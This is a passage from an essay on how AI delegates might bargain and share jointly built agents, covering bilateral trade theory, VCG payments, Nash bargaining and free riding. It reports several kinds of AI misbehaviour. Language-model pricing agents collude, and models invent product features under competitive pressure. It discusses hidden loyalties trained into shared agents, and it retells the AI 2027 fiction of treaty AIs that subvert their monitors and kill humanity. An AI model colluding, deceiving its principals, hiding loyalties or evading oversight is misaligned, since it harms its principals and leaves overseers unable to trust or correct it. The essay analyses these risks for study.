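
A delegate following this rule needs a good estimate of how likely each of the other side's possible values is. Designers might prefer a rule that makes honesty best whatever the other side believes or does. *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (2026) explains that essentially the only such rule that needs no outside money and wastes none is to post a price in advance and let each party accept or refuse. The best posted price in the example is 1/2.

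| Who sets the terms | When the object changes hands | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that owns both sides | *v* is greater than *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| The best voluntary rule | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| A posted price of 1/2 | *v* is above 1/2 and *c* is below it | 1/8 | 75% |
| A broker who maximises its own profit | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

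The broker in the last row keeps half of the remaining gain. It has to restrict trade to make a profit, so a coalition has a reason not to let a profit-seeking company control the only AI mediator.

*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows that destroying part of the buyer's payment can help the traders. For some distributions of values, a rule that lets the buyer pay more than the seller receives leaves them much better off than any posted price does.

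The missing 16% is a share of the gains from trade, not of everything the parties own. A coalition whose members already hold roughly what they need would therefore lose little. Members who depended on constant exchanges would lose more compared with a single owner, who could move the same resources around without loss.

### Paying for honesty

An outside sponsor could make every worthwhile trade happen. The buyer would pay the seller's reported cost, the seller would receive the buyer's reported value, and the sponsor would cover the difference. Each party's report would then affect whether they trade but not the price that party pays or receives, so each does best by reporting honestly. If the buyer reports a value of 0.85 and the seller reports a cost of 0.45, the buyer pays 0.45, the seller receives 0.85 and the sponsor adds 0.40.

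On average the sponsor pays 1/6, which is as much as the trades are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary rule can secure every worthwhile trade with a smaller average subsidy. The buyer and seller can also defraud the sponsor. If the buyer claims a value of 1 and the seller a cost of 0, together they collect 1 unit from the sponsor, even if the object is worthless to both.

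The parties could fund the subsidy themselves if they agreed to the rules before learning their values. Each would pay 1/12 into a fund in advance and expect 1/6 from trading, and the fund would break even on average. A seller who already knew its cost was close to 1 would refuse, because it would almost never sell. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed efficient rules that never need outside money, but a party that already knows its own value can also expect to lose under these rules.

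This is a reason to settle a coalition's bargaining rules early. Humans who don't yet know what they want in the long run are poorly placed to merge their values, but their uncertainty may make them more willing to accept fair rules for future trades.

### Sharing the cost of a project

The sponsor's payments are an example of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) method. Each party's payment depends on how its participation affects everyone else, and its own report affects that payment only by changing the group's decision. In an auction of one item, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

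The method also works for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Suppose a shared facility costs 90 units and is worth 65, 40 and 12 to the three principals. Its total value is 117, so they should build it. Each principal pays only the part of the cost that the others' reported values leave uncovered:

- The first pays 90 − (40 + 12) = 38.
- The second pays 90 − (65 + 12) = 13.
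- The third pays nothing, because the others' values already cover the cost.

No principal can lower its payment by lying, and none pays more than the facility is worth to it. But the payments cover only 51 of the 90 units the facility costs, so somebody else must provide the other 39. The principals could instead split the cost equally and charge extra to anyone whose report changes the decision. This never leaves a shortfall, but the third principal would have to pay 30 units for a facility it values at 12.

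VCG payments are also weak against collusion. If the facility were worth only 35, 35 and 10 to the three principals, they should not build it. But if the first two both claimed a value of 80, each would appear to cover the cost for the other, and nobody would pay anything. This weakness may be worse with AI delegates. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes language models that set prices for competing sellers and arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

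### What AI could change

The theorem depends on its conditions, and AI could help a coalition escape several of them.

**Checkable reports.** Nobody has to reward a party for being honest about a fact it can prove, such as a rival offer, and Di Giovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure would protect the other secrets in its records. But records rarely show how much someone wants something. A principal could also give its delegate a false limit, and partners who inspected the delegate would find that it was faithfully reporting the limit it had been given.

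**Sealed mediators.** A mediator in secure hardware could see both sides' information and reveal only the result. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this to selling an idea. A buyer who has seen the idea can use it without paying, so the seller reveals nothing. If AI agents for both sides meet inside sealed hardware, the buyer's agent can examine the idea while the buyer learns only the agreed output.

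Secrecy makes it safer to tell a mediator the truth but doesn't remove the gain from lying. A mediator that relies on the parties' reports is the coordinator in the revelation principle, so it can do no better than 84% in the standard example. To do better, it would need to learn the true values some other way, perhaps by questioning a delegate that had worked for its principal for years and knew what the principal would accept. The principal would have to allow this and not have prepared the delegate's answers.

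*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that the inefficiency caused by private information becomes negligible when parties settle many independent copies of the same problem together. Each party gets a budget of reports, which must match the known frequency of its preferences.

Suppose two principals share a machine for 100 days. On any day, each is equally likely to need it badly, which makes it worth 10 units, or slightly, which makes it worth 2. If a mediator asks them each morning, both always claim to need it badly, so the mediator can only toss a coin, and the machine produces 6 units a day on average. Suppose instead that each principal must claim a bad need on exactly 50 days. A false claim then leaves one fewer for a day of real need, so each principal does best by saving its claims for the days when it needs the machine badly.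 The average approaches 8 units a day, which is what a single owner would get.

This method needs no money, and Jackson and Sonnenschein found that groups of participants cannot manipulate it. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for a buyer and a seller in which the losses shrink exponentially as more problems are linked. The budget does force some errors, because a party cannot be entirely truthful if its real preferences don't fit the budget, as Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel note in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022). A principal that badly needed the machine on 53 days would have to understate its need on three of them.

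Delegates could negotiate thousands of small matters together, which people would find exhausting. But for the method to work, everyone must know how often each preference occurs, and there must be many similar decisions. A coalition may divide lasting influence over the future only once.

The same two parties may trade repeatedly, with new values each time. In the scheme where each pays 1/12 in advance, a seller with the highest possible cost would lose 1/12 by taking part today. But it would expect to gain 1/12 in each later round. If leaving meant exclusion from those rounds, it would stay as long as it valued the next round at least half as much as the present one. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which repeated trade can be fully efficient.

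AI can make the history of a relationship easier to check. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) considers sellers whose software estimates the most each buyer would pay. A seller can benefit from charging less than that if the relationship is valuable enough, and verifiable evidence can show buyers that the seller is really holding back, though only for the conduct the evidence covers.

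**Divisible goods.** A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, notes that the economist Preston McAfee showed that the result fails in some cases where the parties can trade any quantity. Much of what AI developers would exchange, such as computing time, is divisible, though control of a company or the decision to release a model usually is not.

### Does the loss matter in practice?

In a 2026 online discussion of AI coordination tools, the tools' designers hoped for systems in which lying rarely helps the liar, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to identify. One reader replied that if some loss is unavoidable, designers might as well make honesty fully optimal and accept the loss. The revelation principle supports this reply if the parties are perfectly rational, because any equilibrium that involves lying has an honest equivalent with the same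 results.

Another participant answered that real parties are not perfectly rational. If the best lie depends on details that nobody can calculate, people may exploit each other less than the theory predicts. The participant acknowledged that the idea might not work.

A third reader had seen claims that the losses are small in practice. The first reader had skimmed a paper on the subject and doubted its relevance, because it assumed that each side had only a few possible values. In real bargaining, people can value an opportunity at almost any amount.

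The same doubt applies to *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, in which Othman and Sandholm tested thousands of randomly generated cases. When each side had three possible values, an honest, efficient and voluntary rule without subsidies existed in at least 97% of cases. With ten possible values, such a rule existed in 0.1% to 34% of cases, depending on how they generated the probabilities.

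Othman and Sandholm also describe the necessary subsidies as relatively small, but in one case the subsidy would use up more than four-fifths of the gain from trade. With 20 evenly spread values between 0 and 1, the average subsidy was 0.119, while trade is worth about 0.143 on average.

Experiments with language models give some support to the argument from imperfect rationality. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra completed about 92% of worthwhile trades, compared with limits of around 74% in related theoretical models. The comparison is loose because the copies had no information about the likely range of each other's values, so they could not calculate how much to exaggerate.

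In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that five newer models reached agreement in at least 97.5% of negotiations. But the seller's limit was always below the buyer's, so any price between the two limits would have suited both sides and the theorem did not apply. Models that knew the other side's limit misled their opponents and still got worse prices than models that didn't know it.

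Such clumsiness may not last. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two gained less in total than with the untrained model. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3 models trained on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Principals will want delegates that bargain well, so a coalition should not count on them staying bad at it.

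### Language models under truthful rules

A rule that rewards honesty works only if delegates respond to the reward. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* with a VCG auction among three bidders who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout, bidding for the party with the highest value, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The party with the highest value won every time, so the difference was not visible in the outcomes. With closer values, the same errors could have sent the item to a party that valued it less.

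*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection to VCG payments. They reward a party for reporting its true value, but a language model's preferences can change with its prompt, so it may have no single true value to report. This is a serious problem for an AI that acts for itself. If the AI acts for a principal, its report can at least be compared with what the principal wants, although the principal is then the one harmed by a badly worded prompt.

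Delegates may also fail to notice an incentive. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace. When the models were under pressure to compete, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though they had been told to be honest. The marketplace could not check the products, so it lowered a seller's rating when complaints exceeded the level that honest sellers get by mistake. A lower rating meant fewer sales.

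The penalty alone barely changed the models' behaviour. They became much more honest only when a short note, sent after their rating fell, prompted them to reconsider whatever might have reduced their sales. The note did not mention honesty. With a version of the note that kept the lesson in the model's memory, the false share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 for two commercial ones. Explaining the penalty in every prompt was far less effective. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may connect a loss with its cause without help.

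Ratings suit a marketplace with many similar sales. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a system that must divide a scarce resource among AI agents but can check only a few of their reports. It combines VCG-style payments with audits, so that a lie costs more when it would change who gets the resource. Such a design still needs an auditor that can establish the truth in the cases it examines, and a principal's private wishes are often the hardest thing to audit.

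## A jointly built agent with a bargained mandate

Honest bargaining can produce good terms, but someone has to carry them out, often in situations nobody discussed. The principals could do this by jointly building an AI system, called a compromise agent. It pursues the terms they bargained over, while they and their own delegates keep their separate aims.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an online security system that several companies or nations share. Suppose companies A and B each run a data centre, and an unaligned AI keeps trying to break into both. The companies jointly buy a defence agent that looks for weaknesses, repairs software and cuts off intruders at both sites.

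A's delegate still wants the defence agent to spend more time on A's servers, and B's delegate wants it to spend more on B's, so the companies have not merged their values. The defence agent repairs servers itself, whereas a mediator would suggest which ones to repair first and leave the companies to do it. A contract could require the agent to disconnect any server that contains known malware, but if an intruder tries something new, the agent has to judge what the companies' agreement implies.

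Sharing an agent could also prevent a race. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations that cannot agree on what a shared AI system should do. They may each race to build their own, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

### Dividing the agent's time

Suppose the defence agent can do 100 hours of work a week. An hour on A's servers is worth 1 unit to A. B's servers are harder to protect, so an hour on them is worth half a unit to B. If the agent works all 100 hours, the companies' weekly gains, *u*A and *u*B, satisfy *u*A + 2*u*B = 100. Along this line, called the Pareto frontier, neither company can gain unless the other loses. If talks fail, the companies don't buy the agent and both get nothing.

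Every point on the frontier is efficient, including the one that gives B nothing, so the companies need some other principle to choose between them. Economists have proposed several:

| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Nash's solution | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Largest total | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here it gives A 50 and B 25, a product of 1,250, compared with about 1,111 for equal gains. Another rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, sets the gains in proportion to the most each party could get. A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, so this rule also gives 50 and 25.

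Two of the rules in the table require comparing how much each company cares. Suppose B says protection is really worth three times as much to it, or 1.5 units an hour. The largest-total rule would then give B all 100 hours instead of none. The equal-gains rule would cut B's hours from 66.7 to 40, because B would need fewer hours to match A's gain. B would therefore want to exaggerate its needs under the first rule and understate them under the second. Nash's solution would still give each company 50 hours, because tripling B's gains doesn't change which division has the highest product of gains.

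However, Nash's solution depends on what each party would get without a deal. If A could gain 20 units by building its own defences, the solution would give A 60 and B 20. A therefore has a reason to overstate its alternative, as the principals in the common project did.

Nash's solution can also make a party worse off when the agent improves. Suppose an agent can give companies A and B 6 units each, or give either one 10 and the other nothing. Nash's solution is 6 each, because that gives the highest product of the two payoffs, 36. An upgrade adds a plan that gives A 10 and B 5. Its product is 50, so the solution switches to it and B loses a unit. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids this problem, but under their rule an option that nobody chooses can affect the result.

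### When each side has its own fair rule

If A's delegate insists on Nash's solution and B's insists on equal gains, A demands 50 hours and B demands 66.7, but the agent has only 100. If neither delegate gives way, both companies get nothing, even though each demand follows from a respectable theory of fairness.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one of their games, an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, two players get 4 and 1 if they both go to the first concert, 2 each if they both go to the second, and nothing if they split up. The first concert gives the larger total, while the second gives equal gains. If the players choose the concert by tossing a coin they can both see, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which gives the highest product of their average payoffs.

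The researchers trained agents separately by reinforcement learning and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In two games with several ways to cooperate, agents did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that shared their idea of fairness, and much worse with partners that had a different one. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

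Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable rules. If a partner seemed to follow a different rule, the agent picked again at random from its list, and punished only real cheating. In the repeated concert game, coordination now failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either equality or the largest total ends up with equality whenever its partner accepts only equality. Each principal therefore has a reason to give its delegate a short list, and lists that are too short may not overlap.

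These simple agents knew each other's rewards exactly but could not discuss their principles. Language models can, which may help. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns that AIs able to make credible commitments could also lock in incompatible demands.

Principals can make such failures less harmful even if they cannot prevent them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies instructions that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been under its delegate's default behaviour. For example, A and B could let their delegates bargain as usual but agree to share warnings of attacks if talks fail. This helps only if the milder fallback doesn't make either delegate more stubborn.

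### Why a weighted sum may not work

Suppose the companies settle on 50 hours each. An agent built to maximise a weighted sum of their gains won't reliably produce this split when the frontier is straight. If it counts B's gains exactly twice as much as A's, every division is equally good and it may choose any of them. With any other weights, it gives all 100 hours to one company.

The paperclip and staple AIs in Dai's 2008 example refuse to merge for the same reason. A coin toss between their goals would satisfy both, but in standard decision theory a random choice between two outcomes is never better than both. Two rational AIs may therefore be willing to merge only into an agent that is not rational in the standard sense. Dai attributes this to the theory being about individuals, whereas a merged AI must represent a group.

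One reply is to toss the coin before building the agent. If A and B each have an even chance of getting an agent that works only for them, A expects 50 units and B expects 25, the same as under Nash's solution. The agent they then build can be an ordinary maximiser. The odds need not be even, since a party that would probably win a fight will demand a better chance. But whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to back out, so both must hand over their resources before the toss.

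The problem also shrinks if each extra hour of protection is worth less than the one before, as is probably the case, because the frontier then curves outward. If each company's benefit grew with the square root of its hours, an agent with suitable weights would choose an even split. Critch suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions very slightly to curve a straight frontier, so that the agent can aim for a particular point on it.

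Human principals can also write "50 hours each" into the mandate. Some critics of weighted sums think parties will want to protect fairness directly this way, because no weighted sum of their separate gains includes fairness. This rule is somewhat inefficient, since the agent would have to spend 50 hours on B's servers even in a week when only A was under attack. Countries accept similar inefficiency when they divide power between branches of government.

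### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch proved that this fails when their beliefs differ. In his example, a robot divides a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

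If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet before they see the cake, but no robot with fixed weights can offer it to them. An efficient robot instead works like this:

1. It starts with the weights that the owners bargained over, here one half each.
2. When it observes something, it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner had given to that observation. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1.
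3. It chooses the action with the highest weighted total, using each owner's own beliefs to judge how good the action is for that owner. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets everything.

If the owners had been only 60% sure, Alice's weight would have risen to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, so the robot would have split it. Large bets therefore require either strong disagreement or parties who don't mind risk.

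Using each party's own beliefs also solves Dai's other problem, in which two AIs refuse to merge because they disagree over the combination of a safe. Critch's kind of agent could try both combinations and give the contents to the AI that was right. Each AI would expect 2.7 points from this, compared with 2 from leaving the safe shut.

The same method could shift a lot of power within a lasting agreement. Suppose that in any month the main attack on the data centres exploits either a software flaw or a stolen password. A thinks a flaw is 80% likely each month, and B thinks it is 40% likely. Each month of attacks through flaws doubles A's weight relative to B's, so five such months multiply it by 32. Each month of password attacks triples B's relative weight, so four of those would more than reverse the loss, but B might have almost no protection until then.

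B agreed to this bet but may not honour it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that these agreements help only if the principals are willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. The companies could guarantee each other a minimum number of hours, which would make the bet less attractive at the start but give the loser less reason to leave.

The theorem also assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B expects password attacks because it has seen evidence that A hasn't seen, A should want the evidence more than the bet. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for such information. He also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs. And a company that gains weight when flaws cause trouble has a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired. The theorem does not cover this because it assumes the principals have no further involvement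 once the agent is running. Critch and Russell leave the principals' continuing involvement to future work.

### Writing down the mandate

All these calculations require numbers for what each party wants, which people can rarely supply. Critch points to a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals and learns them by watching that person. A single owner and the machine both benefit when the owner teaches clearly, but when two owners share the machine, each can gain by exaggerating their own needs.

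A party can also actually increase its needs rather than exaggerate them. Suppose the defence agent maximises the total benefit to both companies. A could promise its customers enormous refunds for any interruption, then truthfully report that its servers need more protection. Checking A's present needs would not reveal this tactic, so the companies would have to agree on which date's needs count.

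A narrow mandate avoids much of the problem. The companies can tell an agent to keep intruders out of two buildings without working out everything they value. They would still have to settle some priorities, such as whether the agent may shut down a hospital's website to stop an attack. Companies also merge more easily than countries partly because their goals are narrow, since shareholders can usually state much of what they want in money.

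Because simple goals are easy to combine, parties that hold them may be able to build powerful joint agents quickly. Others may then feel pressure to simplify their own goals to get a deal, before they understand what they are giving up.

### Hidden loyalties

Even with a fair mandate, each company may worry that the other has secretly trained the agent to favour the other's interests. Attestation can show that both data centres run the agreed software and weights, but those weights could contain a hidden loyalty. The loyalty might show only in rare circumstances, such as a war between the owners, which no test would reproduce convincingly.

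Building the agent jointly helps more than inspecting it afterwards. Both companies could choose the training data, watch the training run, and keep their own complete records of it. Each could also have its delegate search for signs of favouritism. These measures protect the weaker builder least, because it may not recognise a trick that the stronger one understands. A neutral expert could help, but in an earlier message, *trade or merge?*, Dai asked who would act as the trusted third party if AIs kept merging until only two remained.

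In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, two rival countries jointly design a superintelligent AI to carry out their treaty, then gradually replace their existing AIs with it while each monitors the other. If one country cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the treaty AI, as well as everything its rival has. The treaty AI would also search for any secret data centres.

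This would make cheating riskier as the replacement proceeds, but it offers little protection at the start. A country that cheats when the replacement is 2% complete might cut the power to those machines. The method also depends on the treaty AI being loyal to the treaty. If one side has corrupted it, each further step strengthens that side.

### Consensus-1

The story of Consensus-1, the treaty AI in *AI 2027*, is a warning about who designs such an agent. By 2029 in the scenario, the United States and China both depend on superintelligent AIs and have built up terrifying arsenals. The two countries' AIs propose that both governments replace these AIs with a successor that wants America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and international monitors watch America replace the old system on all its chips.

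But neither AI is aligned with its country. They have made a real compromise with each other, and Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both. It waits until 2030, when humans can no longer resist, and then kills them all.

The monitors confirmed that the chips ran the new system, but only the AIs that designed it fully understood it, and their loyalty was in doubt. Compromise agents are therefore no substitute for alignment. If principals cannot trust their own delegates, a joint agent built by those delegates may combine the delegates' failures. The two countries also gave up their separate AIs, which left Consensus-1 without a rival. If principals keep separate delegates and those delegates are aligned, they could still notice or resist a betrayal.

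The scenario is fiction. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen considers the deal between the two AIs implausible because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiation would be difficult. The same objections would apply to many treaties between aligned AIs, since a party that expects to win has little reason to share control.

### A court above the agent

Christiano accepts that neither party could be allowed to correct a treaty AI, and often imagines a judiciary correcting it instead. The judiciary would not have to be fast or cheap enough to enforce the treaty itself. But Christiano recognises that someone would have to build the judiciary, and that the same questions would come up again.

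Still, a court is easier to design than an enforcer. The defence agent might respond to thousands of attacks a day, while its court hears a few cases a year, so the court has time for human judges, independent experts and long arguments. It can also have much narrower powers. If it may stop the agent or order it back to its agreed terms, but may not give it new aims, a corrupt court could disable the agent but not turn it into a weapon. Each company's delegate could then protect that company's servers until the court was replaced.

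Suppose each company appoints one judge, who always sides with it, and the two jointly appoint a third. The third judge would settle every dispute, so whoever bribed or threatened that one person would control the outcome. With five joint appointees instead of one, a company would have to win over three of them to get a majority of the seven votes. This doesn't end the regress, but one compromised judge would no longer be enough to control the outcome.

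The agent acts faster than a court can rule, and a ruling cannot undo everything the agent has done. If the agent wrongly wipes A's servers, a ruling six months later will not bring back the data. The mandate could require the agent to prefer reversible actions and to wait for approval before taking certain irreversible ones, but some attacks will not leave time to wait.

The judges also have to understand what the agent is doing. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's American predecessor still needed permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accepted its recommendations, and it had subverted the systems meant to monitor it. A court that relied on the agent's explanations could end up in the same position as those officials. It would need advisers that the agent did not design, perhaps including the delegates of both companies.

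### Terms that no longer fit

A mandate records what the parties wanted when they signed it. Even a loyal agent might keep enforcing terms that both sides now regret, and an agent built to resist pressure from either side might be especially hard to change. This risk matters most for principals who expect their values to develop.

The parties could give the mandate an expiry date. For example, the defence agent could stop after two years unless both companies renewed it. Renewal would let them correct their mistakes and take account of new abilities, such as the upgrade that left B one unit worse off under Nash's solution. But each company might spend the second year preparing for the talks to fail, perhaps by building its own defences to improve its disagreement point. The company that gained most from the agent would then be in a weak bargaining position.

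An amendment rule allows changes before renewal, but if both companies must consent, the one that benefits from an outdated term can demand payment to give it up. Letting the court amend the mandate would avoid this by giving the judges more power. Frequent renewal seems worth the extra bargaining for a limited security service, but for a treaty that prevents war, a gap between agreements could be more dangerous than imperfect terms.

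### Lotteries and later bargaining

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano suggests ways for humans to cooperate without first agreeing on a goal. One is a lottery that gives all the influence to a single winner. Suppose the three principals of the common project each put in 30 units, and a random draw gives one of them control of all 90. The winner has no partners to cheat or bargain with, so it invests everything and ends with 135. Each principal has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 45 units, the same as under full cooperation.

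Each also has a two-in-three chance of ending with nothing. Someone who values the hundredth unit as much as the first might accept that, but most people would not. If a principal values holdings at the square root of their size, keeping 30 units is worth about 5.5 and entering the lottery only about 3.9. Lotteries may therefore suit resources that people don't need for their own lives, such as a claim on distant galaxies.

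A lottery also puts all the resources behind one delegate. Suppose each of the three delegates has an independent 10% chance of being secretly misaligned. If the principals keep their resources separate, the chance that misaligned delegates control everything is 0.1%. A lottery raises that chance to 10%, although the expected share of resources under misaligned control is 10% either way.

Christiano also suggests dividing what a coalition earns and negotiating later about how to use it. The three principals could build a joint investment agent with a short mandate to increase the value of their fund and pay a third of it to each of them every year. They can agree on this while disagreeing about nearly everything else, because money is useful for most goals. No principal has to describe its values, and each can change its mind about how to use its share.

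A treaty AI could use the same principle by enforcing limits on each party's use of resources. A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, another fictional scenario, describes a version of Consensus-1 that stops one AI from using more than 25% of the resources in space and another from using more than 50%, and leaves the rest for humans to distribute. Such an agent has to measure who is using what, which is easier than working out what everyone wants.

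Dividing first can lose the gains from spending together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If each principal cares somewhat about such a cause but more about its own projects, it will spend its share on its own projects, even when all three would be better off funding the cause together. This is the same problem as with the common project, and the principals would need a new agreement to solve it. Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be distributed relatively widely, which is a further argument against lotteries.

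The principals also cannot divide or postpone everything. They may object to some of the ways an investment agent could make money, such as selling weapons, and would have to settle that before the agent started. A defence agent has no profits to divide. If an attack threatens both data centres and the agent can save only one, it has to choose long before the principals could finish bargaining.

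## Large coalitions: joining, free riding and affordable waste

Most of the examples so far have two or three members. A human coalition might have thousands, and it would lose resources to long negotiations, overcautious agreements and people who refused to join. How much waste would be acceptable depends mainly on whether a loss happens once or keeps slowing the coalition's growth.

### A single loss and a slower rate of growth

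Suppose humans control 99 units of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1. If quarrels cause a one-time loss of a tenth of the humans' units, the humans still have 89.1, and the AI's share rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

Now suppose the quarrels destroy nothing, but the humans' resources grow by 9% a year while the AI's grow by 10%. After *t* years, the AI has 1.10^*t* units and the humans have 99 × 1.09^*t*:

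| Years | The AI's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 9% |
| 500 | 49% |

Five centuries of such growth are hard to imagine, because the AI's resources would multiply about 500 billion billion times. If growth reached physical limits after the AI's resources had multiplied a million times, which would take about 145 years, the AI would end with 3.7% of the total. But a wider gap between the growth rates would be dangerous much sooner. If the humans' resources grew by only 5% a year, the AI would have as much as the humans in about 99 years and about 90% of the total after 145.

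In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano argues that the damage from disunity is at most the efficiency that a large coalition gains. This is reassuring if the gain comes once, since a loss of a tenth reduces the humans' share of the total by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the gain raises the growth rate, the yearly losses compound, and the limit on the final loss is much weaker. Human governance would then have to keep the efficiency gap small or close it early.

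In a related example from Christiano, an AI spends everything it has on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of what they have, so the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might undo by taxing savers. Dai is not sure it would happen only once, and thinks humans could lose much of the future's value even if it did.

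The humans could also stop the AI instead of copying it, as Christiano suggests. In the growth example, taking about 0.9% of the AI's resources each year would cancel its advantage. This would be easiest at the start, when the humans have 99 times as much as the AI. But many groups of humans may have to act together, and each would prefer to leave the job to the others.

### Why some members stay out

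Perfect enforcement does not solve this problem, because a contract binds only those who sign it. Suppose two of the three principals in the common project sign a contract to invest and will go ahead whatever the third does. The third gets 45 units by joining and 60 by staying out. Staying out breaks no promise, so nobody can fine the third principal for it.

If the contract takes effect only when all three principals sign, no principal gains by staying out any longer, but each can now block the deal. The last to sign could demand 70 of the project's 135 units, which would leave the others 32.5 each, still more than the 30 each would get without a deal.

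The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can make enforceable agreements at no cost will bargain to an efficient result, a claim known as the Coase theorem. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if agreements are truly voluntary, each person first decides independently whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their simple model of a public good, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient outcome. A kind of coercion restores efficiency, but rival governments may have no higher authority to apply it.

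The three-principal contract shows why small costs matter. If signing is free, a principal loses nothing by signing, even if the others refuse. If signing costs one unit in legal fees, a principal who expects someone else to refuse will save the fee by not signing.

Defenders of the Coase theorem can reply that Dixit and Olson chose a good that its owners cannot withhold from free riders. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) therefore consider goods whose owners can charge for access. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8.

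Suppose instead that one family refuses to contribute. The other's best option is to buy the cheap cable alone and then sell access for 10, for a net gain of 5. The family that refused gains 10, more than it would have gained by sharing the cost. Each family therefore wants to be the one that refuses, but if both refuse, they get no cable. The argument assumes that a family can commit to ignoring offers and that it cannot make its own offer in the meantime. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the second assumption more debatable.

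The waste can be small when owners can charge for access. Ellingsen and Paltseva also model larger groups, in which members share costs equally and outsiders pay for access later. If outsiders keep 60% of the value of that access, the model's formulas imply that 67 of 100 people join and build something about 80% as good as the ideal. The whole population still gets about 96% of the maximum net benefit.

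### Twenty members

Free riding is a bigger problem when nobody can charge for access and the group is large. Suppose 20 principals each have 30 units, and the common project again increases the total investment by half and splits the proceeds equally among everyone. If all 20 invest, each still ends with 45. But a principal's own investment of 30 units now adds only 2.25 to its share. If the project will go ahead anyway, a principal therefore ends with 27.75 more units by staying out than by joining, compared with 15 more when there were three principals.

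The table shows what happens when different numbers of humans invest. The last column assumes that an unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and invests everything at the same return as the humans, who invest a fixed share of their resources each round.

| Principals who invest | Each investor ends with | Each outsider ends with | Share of the possible gain | Round in which the AI overtakes the humans |
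|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | – | 100% | Never |
| 18 | 40.5 | 70.5 | 90% | 136th |
| 14 | 31.5 | 61.5 | 70% | 44th |
| None | – | 30 | 0% | 12th |

Fourteen is the smallest group whose members gain by investing. If exactly 14 sign, none of them wants to leave, because the other 13 would each end with less than 30 if they invested, so they would cancel the project. The six who don't sign benefit without investing, so all 20 would like to be among them.

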